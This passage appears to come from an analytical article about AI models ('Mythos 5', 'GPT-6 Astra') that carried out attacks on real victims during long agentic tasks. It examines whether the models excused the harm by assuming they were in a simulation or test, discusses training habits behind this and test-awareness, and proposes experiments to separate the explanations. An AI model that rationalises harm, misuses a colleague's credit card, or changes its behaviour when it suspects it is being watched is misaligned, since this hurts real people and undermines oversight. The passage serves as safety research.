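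Perhaps the models still believed they were probably in a test, which would explain why a flat statement worked when signs did not. But a woman who points a gun at someone and pulls the trigger is reckless even if she thinks the gun is probably empty. It would also be suspicious if the models gave up this belief only when they were certain it was false, because it was the one belief that let them continue the work.

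The replays raise a further difficulty because their internet was simulated, whereas the original attacks had real victims. A copy that suspected the simulation would have been right, but it might still have told the researchers that attacking was harmful because it thought their question was a test of its character. The institute left GPT-6 Astra out of its main analysis of the replays because that model so often realised it was in a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues don't think such awareness much affected their findings about Mythos 5.

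A habit from training could explain both the belief and the failure to question it. Many of Claude's training tasks use mock websites, so "this isn't real" is often true during training. Anthropic found occasional training episodes in which Mythos 5 excused misconduct this way, such as paying with a colleague's credit card. Anthropic had also left some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task can't be done out of the model's final training, partly because it feared that they made models lazy. A version trained with more of these exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. Anthropic now thinks leaving them out was a mistake, but it has not found a single root cause. Milder forms of biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on.

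Part of the habit may be momentum. Mythos 5 stopped 90 per cent of the time when the last thing it had read was a reminder to stay within the exercise, but only 40 per cent of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. The research model stopped much more readily when it had an approved way to do so. When the researchers told it that it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible, it always gave up within four turns of losing its target.

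The evidence best fits a model that can recognise the harm but has learned to rationalise it in order to finish a task. That habit alone is not an excuse, since we expect a quick-tempered man to control his temper. But he has had years to notice and work on it, whereas Anthropic chose how to train Mythos 5. Some of the blame therefore belongs to Anthropic, and some to the people who left the internet connected. An instance that noticed the risk and went ahead is still partly to blame, if it is a moral agent at all.

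### How to tell the explanations apart

In these experiments, believing that nothing was real also allowed the model to carry on, so it is hard to tell an honest mistake from a convenient one. Researchers could separate the two by giving the model the same mixed evidence but a task it can complete only if the people it deals with are real, such as finding a real volunteer to try out a program. A model that has simply learned to assume that everything is a simulation should still assume so and report that it can't finish, while one that believes whatever suits its task should now decide that the people are real.

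A second experiment could test whether Mythos 5 fails to notice harm or notices it and carries on. Before each step, some copies would write down who the step would affect, and others would write down something irrelevant, such as how many steps they had taken. If attacks became rarer only in the first group, the model could notice harm but needed a prompt to do so. If copies in the first group wrote that nobody would be affected, but fresh copies shown the same facts could see that somebody would, then the capacity to notice harm fails during long tasks. If they wrote that a stranger would be hurt and attacked anyway, they had the information and did not act on it. Giving the same facts to copies with no history of attacking would show how much of the behavior was due to having already attacked.

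Either experiment would work only if the model couldn't tell it was in one, and that is getting harder to ensure. In the institute's 100 exercises, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that someone was making up the results it received.
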